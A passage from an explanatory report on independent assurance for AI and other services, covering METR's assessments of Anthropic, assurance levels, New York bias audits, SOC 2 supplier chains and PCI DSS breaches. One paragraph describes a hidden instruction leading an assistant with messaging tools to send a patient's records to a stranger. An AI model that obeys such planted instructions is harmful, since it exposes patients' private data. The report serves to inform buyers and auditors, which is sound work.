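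| Misalignment review | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic did neither. |
| R&D acceleration | Eleven weeks at the company, staff interviews and internal data | Redact non-public information. METR could disclose that it had done so. |

In the November assessment, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. However, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted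 access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement, a composite of benchmark scores, gave 1.9 times. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR published this range with its conclusion. Few SOC 2 reports include as much information about their possible error.

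However, readers cannot check most of the reasoning. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion about that division.

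METR had seen this evidence but could not show it, so an outsider has to trust METR's judgement. Many people evidently did, since Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the assessment led many to expect faster progress.

There is some basis for that trust, because METR has contradicted Anthropic in public, which an evaluator that only lent its name to the developer's text would be unlikely to do. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the danger from AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a review of the February report, METR (2026) accepted the conclusion but rejected the evidence for it as inadequate. It also found that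 Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a "no".

METR also admits in the Frontier Risk Report that it depends on good relations with the companies. It had a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, but it still stands by its conclusions.

The bigger problem for the hospital is that none of these four evaluations measured how often a note-drafting assistant makes up a drug. The hospital could still use METR's work to judge whether a developer takes severe risks seriously, which might reasonably affect its choice of supplier.

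### Four levels of assurance

With terms this varied, "independently evaluated" can mean almost anything. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves:

- AAL-1: the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and can speak mainly about the properties of a particular system. This level, the peak of practice when the paper appeared, is its recommended baseline for all frontier AI.
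- AAL-2: the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and can draw conclusions about risks across the company. The paper sets this as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3: the auditor takes still fewer assumptions for granted, and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. This is not yet feasible.
- AAL-4: the auditor can rule out deception by the company on anything that matters materially. This is not yet feasible either.

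The obstacles to the top two levels are organisational as well as technical, and the paper calls for research and early pilots to remove them. Until they are removed, no auditor can rule out that a frontier developer has hidden something important.

The paper dates from January 2026. METR's autumn work at Anthropic arguably went beyond AAL-1, because the team used interviews and internal records to study a question about the whole company. It is less clear that the work reached AAL-2, because Brundage and colleagues list the allocation of computing power among the things an auditor may need to see, and Anthropic dropped the check that covered it.

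The assurance levels describe how thoroughly the auditor investigated, so a deployer should check the level before reading the conclusion. At AAL-1, a finding of no serious problems partly reflects what the company showed the auditor.

### Bias audits in New York City

New York City has tried requiring deployers to obtain a behavioural audit. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion needs an independent bias audit from the past year. It must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

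The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rough warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it does not stop an employer that publishes a low one from continuing to use the tool.

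Many employers buy these tools, so a vendor has reason to commission one audit on several customers' data and give it to all of them. Under the city's rules, an employer may rely on an audit that uses other employers' data only if it has given the auditor data from its own use of the tool or has never used the tool before.

Pooled data can still hide a disparity at one employer. Suppose a large employer's tool selects 400 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 1. At a small employer, the same tool selects 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.5. Combined, the tool selects 440 of 1,100 men and 420 of 1,100 women, a ratio of about 0.95. The small employer has contributed its data and may rely on the audit, even though the tool selects women at half the rate of men there.

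Few employers seem to have published an audit of any kind. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job-seeker might and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer with no posted audit ignored the law or had no tool to audit, and the paper's title refers to this uncertainty.

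The New York State Comptroller later examined the city's enforcement in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The responsible city department had received two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and staff failed to route three-quarters of them correctly.

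Local Law 144 has produced little evidence on whether bias audits reduce bias, because so few results have been published. It has produced better evidence about self-selection, since employers largely decide whether they have a tool that needs auditing, much as vendors under AIUC-1 decide which agent to certify. A buyer can therefore infer very little from the absence of an audit.

### Why a good result may not carry over

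The New York rule on pooled data addresses a problem with every behavioural test. Suppose the hospital's vendor has a competent outsider check 3,000 draft notes in January, and none contains an invented drug. This is excellent evidence about the system that produced those notes, but by June the hospital may be using a system that differs in several ways.

The vendor may have moved to a new version of the model since the attestation. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI offered under one name. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent. Those models are long out of date, and newer versions usually improve on most tasks, but a model that is better on average can still be worse at the task a deployer needs.

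An assistant's behavior also depends on its instructions. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar et al., 2023) found that changing only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and punctuation, could change one small model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. Today's models are probably much less sensitive to formatting, but hospitals also change what the prompts ask for. If a department's template asks for "all current medications, including any the patient is likely to be taking", it encourages the assistant to guess.

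Giving an AI system new tools and data changes the harm its errors can cause. An assistant that can only draft text may respond to a hidden instruction by writing a strange note, which the doctor deletes. If the same model can also send messages, that instruction could make it send a patient's records to a stranger. A test of the first set-up doesn't cover that harm, even if the model is identical. Similarly, testing an assistant on recordings from a quiet office gives only weak evidence of how it will perform in a noisy emergency department.

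A test result may also not hold for a different group of people. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested software from the records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. The study measured how often the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic's documentation reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the study found 0.63. At the alert setting studied, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Different definitions of sepsis may explain part of the gap, but a hospital that relied on Epic's figure would have expected a much better tool.

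Frequent retesting addresses some of this well. If a harmful change arrives at a random time and the next test catches it, the change stays in place for about six weeks on average with quarterly tests and six months with annual ones. Brundage and colleagues want to shorten the delay further with automated monitoring of whatever changes fast and extra reviews after major events such as a new release or a serious incident. They would keep occasional deep assessments for things that change more slowly, such as safety culture.

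They also want every finding to state the assumptions it depends on, called validity conditions, and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. The January result might hold only for one named version of the model, with no permission to send messages, in English-language consultations with adults. A children's hospital would know at once that the result doesn't apply to it. These conditions take little effort to write and would prevent many of the worst misreadings.

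Retesting is least useful for checking the changes a deployer makes. AIUC can rerun its tests every quarter, but it runs them on the set-up the vendor submitted, without the hospital's templates or patients. A vendor that faces the same questions four times a year may also learn to pass them without improving its assistant, so the tester has to keep writing new ones. The hospital could check the assistant more directly by running a few hundred of its own recorded consultations through it, with the patients' consent, and having clinicians compare the notes with the recordings.

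## How assurance passes down a chain of suppliers

The companies that supply the hospital's vendor with servers and a language model have their own audit reports. The vendor's SOC 2 report usually excludes those companies' controls, so a hospital that wants assurance about the whole service has to combine information from several documents.

### Five companies behind one note

Suppose a doctor finishes a consultation and the assistant starts writing the note. The vendor's application, which runs on a cloud host's servers, here Amazon Web Services (AWS), turns the recording into a transcript. It sends the transcript to a gateway such as LiteLLM, software that holds the access keys and passes requests to language models. The gateway forwards the transcript to a model developer, here OpenAI, whose model drafts the note. The assistant then checks a dose in an outside tool, a drug database. Five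 companies have handled part of the consultation, and the hospital has a contract with only one of them.

The two largest suppliers, OpenAI and AWS, publish the most about their audits. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists its API, which other companies' software uses to reach its models, as in scope for SOC 2 and for two ISO standards on security and privacy. According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, the latest SOC 2 report runs from July 2025 to June 2026 and covers every category except processing integrity. Ernst & Young audits AWS, according to AWS's *SOC* page. AWS keeps its SOC 2 report confidential but publishes a summary of it, called a SOC 3 report.

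| Company | Evidence it might hold | What the hospital can see |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's vendor | SOC 2 report, ISO 42001 certificate | Both, the report under a confidentiality agreement |
| Gateway | SOC 2 report, if a company hosts the gateway. If the vendor runs open-source software itself, only the vendor's own audit can cover it. | Perhaps a name on the vendor's list of suppliers |
| OpenAI | SOC 2 report, ISO certificates | The public list of products in scope. The SOC 2 report requires an account on OpenAI's portal. |
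| AWS | SOC 2 and SOC 3 reports, many certificates | The SOC 3 summary, and the SOC 2 report after opening an account |
| Drug database | Possibly nothing | Nothing, unless the hospital asks |

The hospital can therefore learn a lot about AWS's data centres, which are probably the safest part of the arrangement, but almost nothing about the gateway.

Vendors cannot always forward a supplier's report. In *Share SOC Type 2 report with clients*, a thread on the AWS re:Post forum, a vendor asked whether it could give AWS's report to healthcare clients who demanded one before doing business. The reply said this depends on the terms on the report's first page. AWS suggests that the client open its own free account and download the report, which is easier. OpenAI sets stricter terms for the copies of its report that Salesforce, a business software company, offers customers. According to Salesforce's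 *SOC 2 Report* page, a recipient may use the report only to evaluate OpenAI's services for its own company, and needs OpenAI's consent to show it to outsiders.

A hospital that obtains a report from its vendor's supplier may have no right to rely on it. In OneTrust's *SOC 2 Report for Certification Automation* (2026), which covers a compliance-software product, the auditor Schellman limits reliance to "specified users" such as OneTrust's customers. Anyone else reads the report at their own risk and gains no rights against Schellman. The hospital is a specified user of its own vendor's report, but it may not be one for reports from that vendor's suppliers, because it is only a customer of their customer.

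If the vendor used Anthropic's model instead, the hospital would find an ISO 42001 certificate, which OpenAI's list does not include. The chain would also branch to three cloud hosts, Google Cloud, AWS and Microsoft Azure, according to ConductAtlas' *Cloud Infrastructure Subprocessors (Worldwide Scope)*.

### Carve-outs and inclusive reports

A supplier is a subservice organisation if the audited company needs the supplier's controls, as well as its own, to keep its commitments. For these suppliers, "management may elect to use the inclusive method or the carve-out method", according to an AICPA comparison on the US Department of Labor's website (2022). "Management" here means the vendor's management, so the hospital does not get to choose the method.

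Under the inclusive method, the vendor's auditor tests the controls at both the vendor and its supplier, and one report covers both. That suits the hospital, but the supplier has to cooperate. A small gateway company might agree, but AWS would have to admit the auditors of a great many customers. It doesn't offer customers tours of its data centres, because each visit would bring an outsider close to other customers' equipment.

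Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* explains that under the carve-out method, the vendor describes the supplier's services and the types of controls it expects the supplier to have. The auditor does not examine those controls, so the customer has to get assurance about them some other way, usually by reading the supplier's own report. Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* calls carve-out "by far the more common approach".

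The AICPA does not allow this in its separate examination of a company's cybersecurity risk management programme, where management must take responsibility for every control, including those that suppliers perform.

The AI evaluator METR has published a SOC 2 report on the platform where it runs its tests. In the *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025), the audit firm Insight Assurance writes of AWS's controls that "we have not evaluated the suitability of the design or operating effectiveness". It gives a favourable opinion on the design of METR's own controls, but only "if the subservice organization [AWS] applied the complementary controls" that METR had assumed. The auditor does not check that condition, but METR's management does so indirectly by reviewing AWS's SOC 2 report every year.

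The vendor also makes the first decision about which suppliers count as subservice organisations. METR's platform connects to major AI providers, yet its report lists only AWS as a subservice organisation. This is reasonable for METR, which uses the models mainly to test them. If the hospital's vendor also left out its AI provider, its report might not mention OpenAI's controls at all, even though every transcript goes to OpenAI. A good auditor should object to that omission, and a hospital can check for it by looking for the model developer's name in the report.

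### Controls that each company leaves to another

A report with a carve-out lists the controls that the vendor assumes its supplier performs. It may also list controls that the customer must perform, which accountants call complementary user entity controls. The software company minware (2025), for example, asserts that its controls met the criteria over a full year, provided that its suppliers and customers performed the controls expected of them.

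A hospital's vendor might assume in its SOC 2 report that the hospital will tell it when a doctor leaves. But the hospital's personnel office tells only the hospital's IT team, which closes the doctor's email account but doesn't know to tell the vendor because it has never seen the report. The doctor can still open patients' notes from home. The vendor and its auditor have done what they promised, but the hospital has failed to perform a control it didn't know it was responsible for.

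The same thing can happen between the vendor and AWS. Schellman advises companies that carve out a supplier to read the supplier's report for exceptions and for the controls the supplier expects its customers to perform, then check that they perform those controls effectively. Even if AWS secures its buildings, a customer can still misconfigure its own firewall, as Capital One did before its 2019 breach.

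METR's report shows how easily the division of responsibility between a company and its suppliers can become unclear. It assumes only two controls at AWS: physical security at the data centres and the destruction of old hardware. But METR's description also attributes the firewall around its applications to a platform provider, and that firewall is not among the assumed controls. The report also makes AWS responsible for designing and configuring METR's system within AWS. For the AI service Bedrock, at least, AWS's *Configuration and vulnerability analysis in Amazon Bedrock* instead describes configuration as a responsibility that AWS shares with the customer.

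METR is probably not exposed, because the sentence reads like boilerplate and the report also shows METR managing its own infrastructure. At a less careful company, the same sentence could mean that nobody had checked the settings.

### Shared-responsibility tables

A shared-responsibility table reduces this confusion by giving every task an owner. Cloud providers publish general versions. In card security, PCI DSS requires a company to record which requirements it manages itself, which each supplier manages and which they share. A table for the hospital might start like this:

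| Task | AWS | Vendor | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the data centre | Does this | – | – |
| Decide who can open stored recordings | Supplies the settings | Chooses them | – |
| Remove a departing doctor's access | – | Closes the account | Tells the vendor |
| Check that the drug database is accurate | – | ? | ? |
| Warn doctors about a new model | – | ? | ? |

The question marks are the most useful part of the table, because the hospital and the vendor can settle them before signing the contract. But the table records only who should do each task, so the hospital still needs evidence that they do it.

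### Reports for different months

A carve-out opinion assumes that the supplier's controls worked throughout the period it covers. OneTrust's report covers May 2025 to April 2026 and makes this assumption about its cloud host, AWS. AWS's own report covers April 2025 to March 2026 (Bajwa, Jain and Murphy, 2026, *Spring 2026 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available*), which includes all but the last of those twelve months. April 2026 falls in AWS's next report, due in late November. A customer who received OneTrust's report in May 2026 and wanted to check the assumption for the whole period would therefore have to wait about six months.

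That is a good match by most standards, because AWS issues a twelve-month SOC 2 report every six months. Fragment also uses AWS, but its *2025 SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2025) covers only 10 February to 10 May 2025. If the hospital's vendor sent a report for those three months alongside OpenAI's latest, which starts in July 2025, the periods covered would not overlap.

Reports can also be old when they arrive. METR's report describes its controls as of 1 August 2025, and the auditor signed it on 16 December. In June 2026, Salesforce was passing on an OpenAI report that covered a period ending in June 2025. OpenAI's next report could not have been ready, because it covered the year to 30 June 2026.

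Vendors often cover the time since the last audit with a bridge letter. Sensiba's *Understanding Bridge Letters for SOC 2* points out that the letter comes from the vendor, not the auditor. Linford & Co notes that the AICPA's SOC guidance sets no requirements for it. In the sample letter in CompliancePoint's *What is a SOC 2 Bridge Letter?*, the vendor states that it has had no breaches or control failures that would affect the report and still follows the same policies. It also calls the letter a "self-assertion".

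A bridge letter is still worth requesting, because a vendor takes a legal risk if it lies in writing, and one that refuses to sign may have had an incident. But not every company offers a bridge letter for SOC 2. Salesforce's page for its Data Cloud product, *SOC 1 Bridge (Gap) Letter* (2026), offers letters only for the SOC 1 report, which concerns customers' financial accounts.

Bridge letters also go out of date. AWS updates its letter every month, but in June 2026 the copy on Salesforce's *SOC 1 Bridge (Gap) Letter* (2025) page was from August 2025.

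### The audited product and the one in use

Suppose the vendor gets its model through Bedrock, which offers models from several developers, instead of directly from OpenAI. AWS's *System and Organization Controls 3 (SOC 3) Report* (2024) includes Bedrock in its scope but states that the models "are not included in the design of the controls". AWS's audit therefore covers the service that delivers the model, while the developer's audit may cover only the developer's own API. The hospital would have to ask whether any audit covers the model as the vendor uses it.

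A single setting can also take patient data outside the scope of an agreement. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* lists what the company's agreement on American health data covers. (The agreement is a contract, not an audit report, but a hospital can misread its scope in the same way.) The agreement covers ChatGPT for Healthcare but not "improved memory", a feature that draws on a user's past chats. The feature is off by default, and if an administrator turns it on, doctors must not enter patient data when using it. The agreement also doesn't automatically extend to connected outside services. If a hospital connects a drug database to ChatGPT and sends it anything that identifies a patient, the hospital should check what agreement covers that data.

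KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) advises buyers to compare a report's scope with the specific systems, services and locations they rely on. Location is easy to forget. AWS adds a new region to its SOC reports only at the next review cycle, so a vendor that moves recordings to a newly opened region may be storing them outside the scope of those reports for some months, even though it still uses AWS.

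### What a small company gains from a large one

Relying on a supplier's audit is often the right decision. With about 30 staff, METR could not sensibly build data centres in several places, guard them and destroy every discarded disk. It also chose a managed platform partly to avoid the complexity of running its own network, and the platform automatically replaces failed parts of METR's applications. AWS can spread the cost of such work, and of the audits that check it, over a huge number of customers.

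The hospital's vendor likewise gets real protection from AWS as well as paperwork. A company of ten people that keeps patients' recordings on AWS will almost certainly protect them better against burglary, fire and hardware failure than it would with a server in a cupboard.

Some schemes have formal rules for passing assurance from a supplier to its customers. HITRUST, a security certification common in American healthcare, lets AWS's customers count some of AWS's controls towards their own certificates. Customers must use only the AWS services within the scope of HITRUST and apply the controls they are still responsible for. AWS supplies a matrix of the requirements they can inherit.

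### Five reports at 95 per cent

Suppose each of the five companies has a report that is sound with probability 0.95. If the reports' soundness is independent, the probability that all five are sound is 0.95^5, or about 0.77. A hospital with good reason to trust each report therefore still has a nearly one-in-four chance that at least one is unsound. To be 95 per cent confident that all five are sound, it would need about 99 per cent confidence in each.

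The 0.95 figure is only an illustration. A false pass can also mislead companies further along the chain. In *Delve*, the anonymous deepdelver (2026) alleges that this happened to firms that worked with Delve's clients.

The five failures are unlikely to be independent, since two companies may share an auditor or a cloud host. The chance that all five reports are sound ranges from 0.75 (1 − 5 × 0.05) if failures never coincide to 0.95 if they always do. Shared failures make it more likely that all five reports are sound, but they do more damage when they happen.

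The calculation also leaves out the handovers. All five reports can be sound while the departed doctor's account stays open. This example has five handovers. The vendor has one each with the hospital, the gateway, AWS and the drug database, and the gateway has one with OpenAI. If each handover also has an independent 0.95 probability of working, the chance that everything is in order falls to 0.95^10, or about 0.60.

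However, an unsound report may not lead to patient harm. Perhaps nobody attacks the weak control, or another control makes up for it. If the vendor encrypts its recordings properly, a disk that AWS failed to destroy may reveal nothing. Some suppliers may not matter for a given harm. If the drug database receives only the name of a drug, a thief who steals its logs learns nothing about any patient. The hospital can then ignore that report when it considers confidentiality, and the figure for the other four is 0.95^4, or about 0.81. The database still matters for accuracy, because a wrong answer from it could put a wrong dose in the note.

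The hospital should therefore start with the companies that can read the transcript or change the note, however small they are. It should ask about the gateway first, because every transcript passes through it and the hospital has seen no report on it.

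## Certified companies and breaches in payment card security

Card payments also pass through a chain of suppliers, and businesses in that chain have relied on one another's security certificates for more than twenty years. Some certified companies have lost millions of card numbers. In early 2014, Digital Transactions described a "growing list" of retailers and processors that had reported a breach less than a year after passing an inspection. Visa responds that none of the breached companies was complying at the time of the breach.

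### How PCI DSS assessment works

Five card brands, including Visa and MasterCard, founded the PCI Security Standards Council in 2006. The Council maintains the card data security standard, PCI DSS, and the brands enforce it by contract. Visa's *Account information security program and PCI Protect cardholder data* requires a merchant's bank to ensure that the merchant and its suppliers comply, and Visa can charge the bank if they don't. US federal law doesn't require compliance, though a few states' laws refer to the standard.

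The checks on a merchant depend on how many card transactions it handles. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) describes the usual tiers. Every merchant completes a self-assessment questionnaire, and every quarter an approved scanning vendor probes its systems over the internet. Merchants with more than 6 million transactions a year also need an on-site audit by a qualified security assessor, as do some with 1 to 6 million. The assessor inspects network and database settings, checks software patches and interviews staff.

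Most merchants are small and complete a questionnaire instead of being examined by an assessor. The most comprehensive questionnaire has 340 questions, and Rahaman and colleagues count only 31 whose answers a scanner could verify automatically. For the rest, the bank largely relies on what the merchant reports.

Merchants depend on processors to carry card details from the shop to the card networks. A florist can't audit its processor, but it can check whether the processor is on Visa's public list of compliant service providers.

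### Heartland Payment Systems

Heartland processed 4.2 billion transactions a year for more than 250,000 businesses. In *Heartland Payment Systems*, Cheney (2010) recounts a breach at the company, based on a workshop that its chief executive, Robert Carr, led at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The breach began with a web form that had eight-year-old code and was vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the website runs them.

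Attackers used the form to enter Heartland's corporate network in late 2007. They spent almost six months hiding and looking for a way into the separate payment network. Heartland passed its yearly PCI DSS assessment in April 2008, when the attackers were probably already inside its corporate network. They reached the payment system in May, according to a company statement reproduced in *Three processors breached all claim to have been compliant* (2009), and installed software that copied card numbers as they passed through it.

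Heartland disclosed the breach on 20 January 2009. According to a court document quoted in Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Heartland Payment Systems*, thieves stole more than 130 million card numbers from Heartland and the grocery chain Hannaford combined.

In March Visa took Heartland off its list. Softpedia's *Vista removes the two payment processors from its list* (2009) reported that industry experts thought merchants who had relied on the list might now face fines themselves. Ellen Richey, Visa's chief enterprise risk officer, acknowledged that Heartland had validated its compliance. In a speech quoted in Dissent's *Visa Security Summit opens with no sympathy for Heartland* (2009), she blamed "the lack of ongoing vigilance in maintaining compliance".

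Heartland passed a new assessment and was back on the list on 4 May, with two years of probation to serve. According to Electronic Payments International, MasterCard fined the company for allegedly failing to act correctly after discovering the breach, and Heartland called the fine "illegal". Heartland also agreed to pay up to $60 million to the banks that had issued Visa cards.

Richey's explanation doesn't fit the dates well. The flaw in the web form had existed for years, during which assessors repeatedly certified the company, and Heartland said it had changed nothing significant between April and May 2008. Either the assessors didn't examine the form or they missed the flaw. Carr advised giving auditors a wide enough scope, since the thieves had reached the payment network through a different network.

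### Target and Trustwave

The security firm Trustwave certified the American retailer Target as compliant on 20 September 2013, as Target's chief financial officer confirmed in a written answer to the Senate (Mulligan, 2014, in *Written Questions for the Record of Chairman Leahy*). He told a later hearing that Target had met about 300 requirements. Intruders entered Target's network on 12 November, 53 days after it was certified.

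*A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report for the US Senate Commerce Committee, reconstructs the attack mostly from press reports. The attackers got into Target's network with a password stolen from Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor that had remote access for billing and project management. By 30 November they had put malware on most of Target's tills. Target's security software raised urgent alerts that day and again on 2 December, when card data began to leave the network, but nobody stopped the attack. The Justice Department warned Target on 12 December. Target confirmed the breach and removed most of the malware three days later, then told the public on 19 December. The thieves had taken about 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million people.

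Target may have broken parts of PCI DSS. For example, the standard requires companies to remove or change default accounts, and the attackers may have used one in management software. But the standard also had gaps. It required a second login step for remote access to payment networks, but the contractor's billing system wasn't technically part of one. The malware read card data in the tills before Target encrypted it. Troy Leach, the Council's chief technology officer, said in an article reposted on BreachExchange that PCI DSS did not require encryption at the point of sale or inside a merchant's own network. A compliant shop could therefore have had unencrypted card numbers in its tills, where this malware read them.

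Target expected the card brands to dispute its certificate, and predicted in its annual filing that their investigator would "claim that we were not in compliance" (quoted in Star Tribune's *Target expects challenge from card companies over data breach*). Richey told senators in March 2014 that Visa had not yet seen a breach at a company that was fully compliant at the time (the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Hearing 113-531*).

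Trustmark National Bank and Green Bank sued Target and its assessor, Trustwave, in Chicago on 24 March 2014, seeking at least $5 million for the cost of cancelling and replacing cards. They accused both companies of negligence and said that Trustwave had monitored Target's network. Digital Transactions noted that lawsuits against providers of PCI services over breaches were rare. In an open letter quoted in SC Magazine's *Trustwave responds to Target breach lawsuit, bank drops out*, Trustwave's chief executive replied that Target had not outsourced its security to Trustwave and that Trustwave did not monitor the network.

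The suit lasted a week. Trustmark withdrew on 28 March and Green Bank on 31 March, according to American Banker's *Green Bank Withdraws Suit Against Trustwave, Target*. Neither gave a reason, and both kept the right to sue again. The case ended before a court could decide whether an assessor owes anything to a bank that loses money after a certified merchant's breach.

### A shop with 35 security flaws

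Two famous breaches can't show how often certification goes wrong, because a company that passes and is never attacked doesn't make the news. Rahaman and colleagues tested the scanners directly. They built BuggyCart, an online shop based on real e-commerce software, and gave it 35 security flaws. A scanner working over the internet could in principle find 29 of them. The other six were storage flaws, such as keeping passwords in plain text. Under the Council's rules, a merchant must fix 26 of the 29 before a scanner may certify it.

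The researchers then ordered scans from six companies, four of them on the Council's approved list. Each company first scanned the shop with all its flaws. The researchers fixed only what that company required, ordered another scan, and counted the flaws that remained when the shop passed.

| Scanner and price | Approved by the Council | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left at certification |
|---|---|---|---|
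| Scanner 2, $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 5, $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 1, $2,995 a year, and Scanner 4, $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 6, $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3, $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |

All six scanners certified a shop that still had serious flaws. Scanners 1 and 4 share a row because Scanner 4 runs on Scanner 1's infrastructure, so a merchant could pay six times as much for the same scan. The study doesn't name the companies, partly because some forbid customers from publishing test results. This restriction also makes it hard for merchants to find out which scanners work well.

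Some flaws got through because the scanners didn't detect them. All six missed the SQL injection flaws on the shop's login pages, the same type of weakness that had let attackers into Heartland more than a decade earlier, although each sent the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests. Such flaws are hard to find from outside. The researchers ran four general website scanners on the flaws that the PCI scanners had missed. Two commercial products found none of them, and two open-source tools found one each. Scanner 2 also reported an SQL injection flaw that didn't exist, and the researchers had to alter the shop to clear the report.

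The scanners also passed some flaws they had detected, which is harder to excuse. All six detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, an automatic failure under the Council's guidelines, but only Scanners 2 and 5 required a fix. The study concludes that five of the six broke the guidelines by passing flaws they had detected (its abstract says none followed them fully). Merchants pay for their own scans, so a strict scanner risks losing customers.

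The researchers also used 17 non-disruptive checks to examine 1,203 live websites that took card payments. They found at least one flaw on 94 per cent of the sites. They found at least one flaw that the rules required the owner to fix on 86 per cent, and two or more such flaws on 43 per cent.

The researchers behind the 86 per cent figure assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan, because banks require one, but did not see the certificates. Lax scanners or banks that never read the scan reports could explain the result. Much of the total also comes from one check, which 760 sites failed because they loaded scripts from elsewhere without verifying that nobody had tampered with them. Far fewer had the most alarming flaws, such as failing to switch visitors to an encrypted connection (169 sites) or exposing a database to the internet (59 sites).

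The Council passed the paper to the companies that run its approval tests for scanners. It told the researchers that it keeps changing those tests so that scanners can't game them, and that it warns or removes scanners after customers complain. The experiment dates from 2019, so the products may have improved since. It covered only six scanners and no on-site audits, so it doesn't measure how good the assessors at Heartland and Target were.

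Its method would suit AI certificates well. Someone could submit an assistant with known faults to several certifiers and count how many passed it.

### Was any breached company compliant?

Richey stated Visa's position most firmly in March 2009, when she said that "no compromised entity has yet been found to be in compliance" at the time of a breach (CU Times, 2009). Verizon, which assesses companies against PCI DSS and also investigates breaches, reported in 2017 that the same was true of the breaches it had investigated.

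The claim relies on a distinction between passing an assessment and meeting every requirement at the time of the attack. Heartland and Target had both passed. A contributor to Finextra's *PCI compliance through the looking glass* called the distinction "a clever get-out for Visa". The distinction is real, but merchants could see only that a company had passed. A merchant who checked Visa's list in June 2008 would have found nothing wrong with Heartland.

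If Visa withdraws a company's compliant status after every breach, no breach can count against the standard. Visa's current rules do allow for another result, since Visa may waive its charges if a forensic investigation finds no evidence that the company was non-compliant before or during the breach. In principle, one such finding would refute the claim that no compliant company has been breached.

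In practice, an investigator is unlikely to find that a breached company was fully compliant. Suppose that on any given day a company has a 99 per cent chance of meeting each of 300 requirements, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting them all is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so a thorough investigator would find about 19 in 20 such companies non-compliant, whether or not they had been breached. At a breached company, the investigator also knows where the thieves got in, and so where to look first.

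Defenders of the standard reply that controls do lapse between assessments, and they have figures to support this. According to Violino (2015), Verizon found that only 29 per cent of organisations were still fully compliant less than a year after validation. Verizon's later figures rose to 55.4 per cent for 2016 and then fell to 27.9 per cent for 2019. According to American Banker's *Full PCI compliance dips while security threats mount*, the 2019 figure came from 334 compliance reports from 60 countries. Verizon's *2024 payment security report key insights* (2024) found that only about half of the organisations surveyed could keep up regular testing of their systems.

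Verizon also found that breached companies had lower compliance with 10 of the standard's 12 main requirements, Information Security Buzz reported. In 2018 eWeek quoted a Verizon figure that only 8.4 per cent of organisations with a confirmed card breach had been meeting the requirement to track and monitor access. These findings are better evidence for the standard than Visa's blanket claim because they identify which controls were missing. The breach at Target, where staff didn't act on the alerts, shows how a failure in monitoring can matter.

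However, the more often companies lapse, the less Visa's claim proves. If thieves chose ten companies at random and 55.4 per cent of all companies were compliant, the chance that all ten victims were non-compliant would be 0.446^10, or about 1 in 3,200. Ten non-compliant victims would then strongly suggest that compliance protects companies. If only 27.9 per cent were compliant, the chance would be 0.721^10, or about 1 in 26, and the same finding would be much weaker evidence. Both calculations also assume that investigators are no stricter than ordinary assessors.

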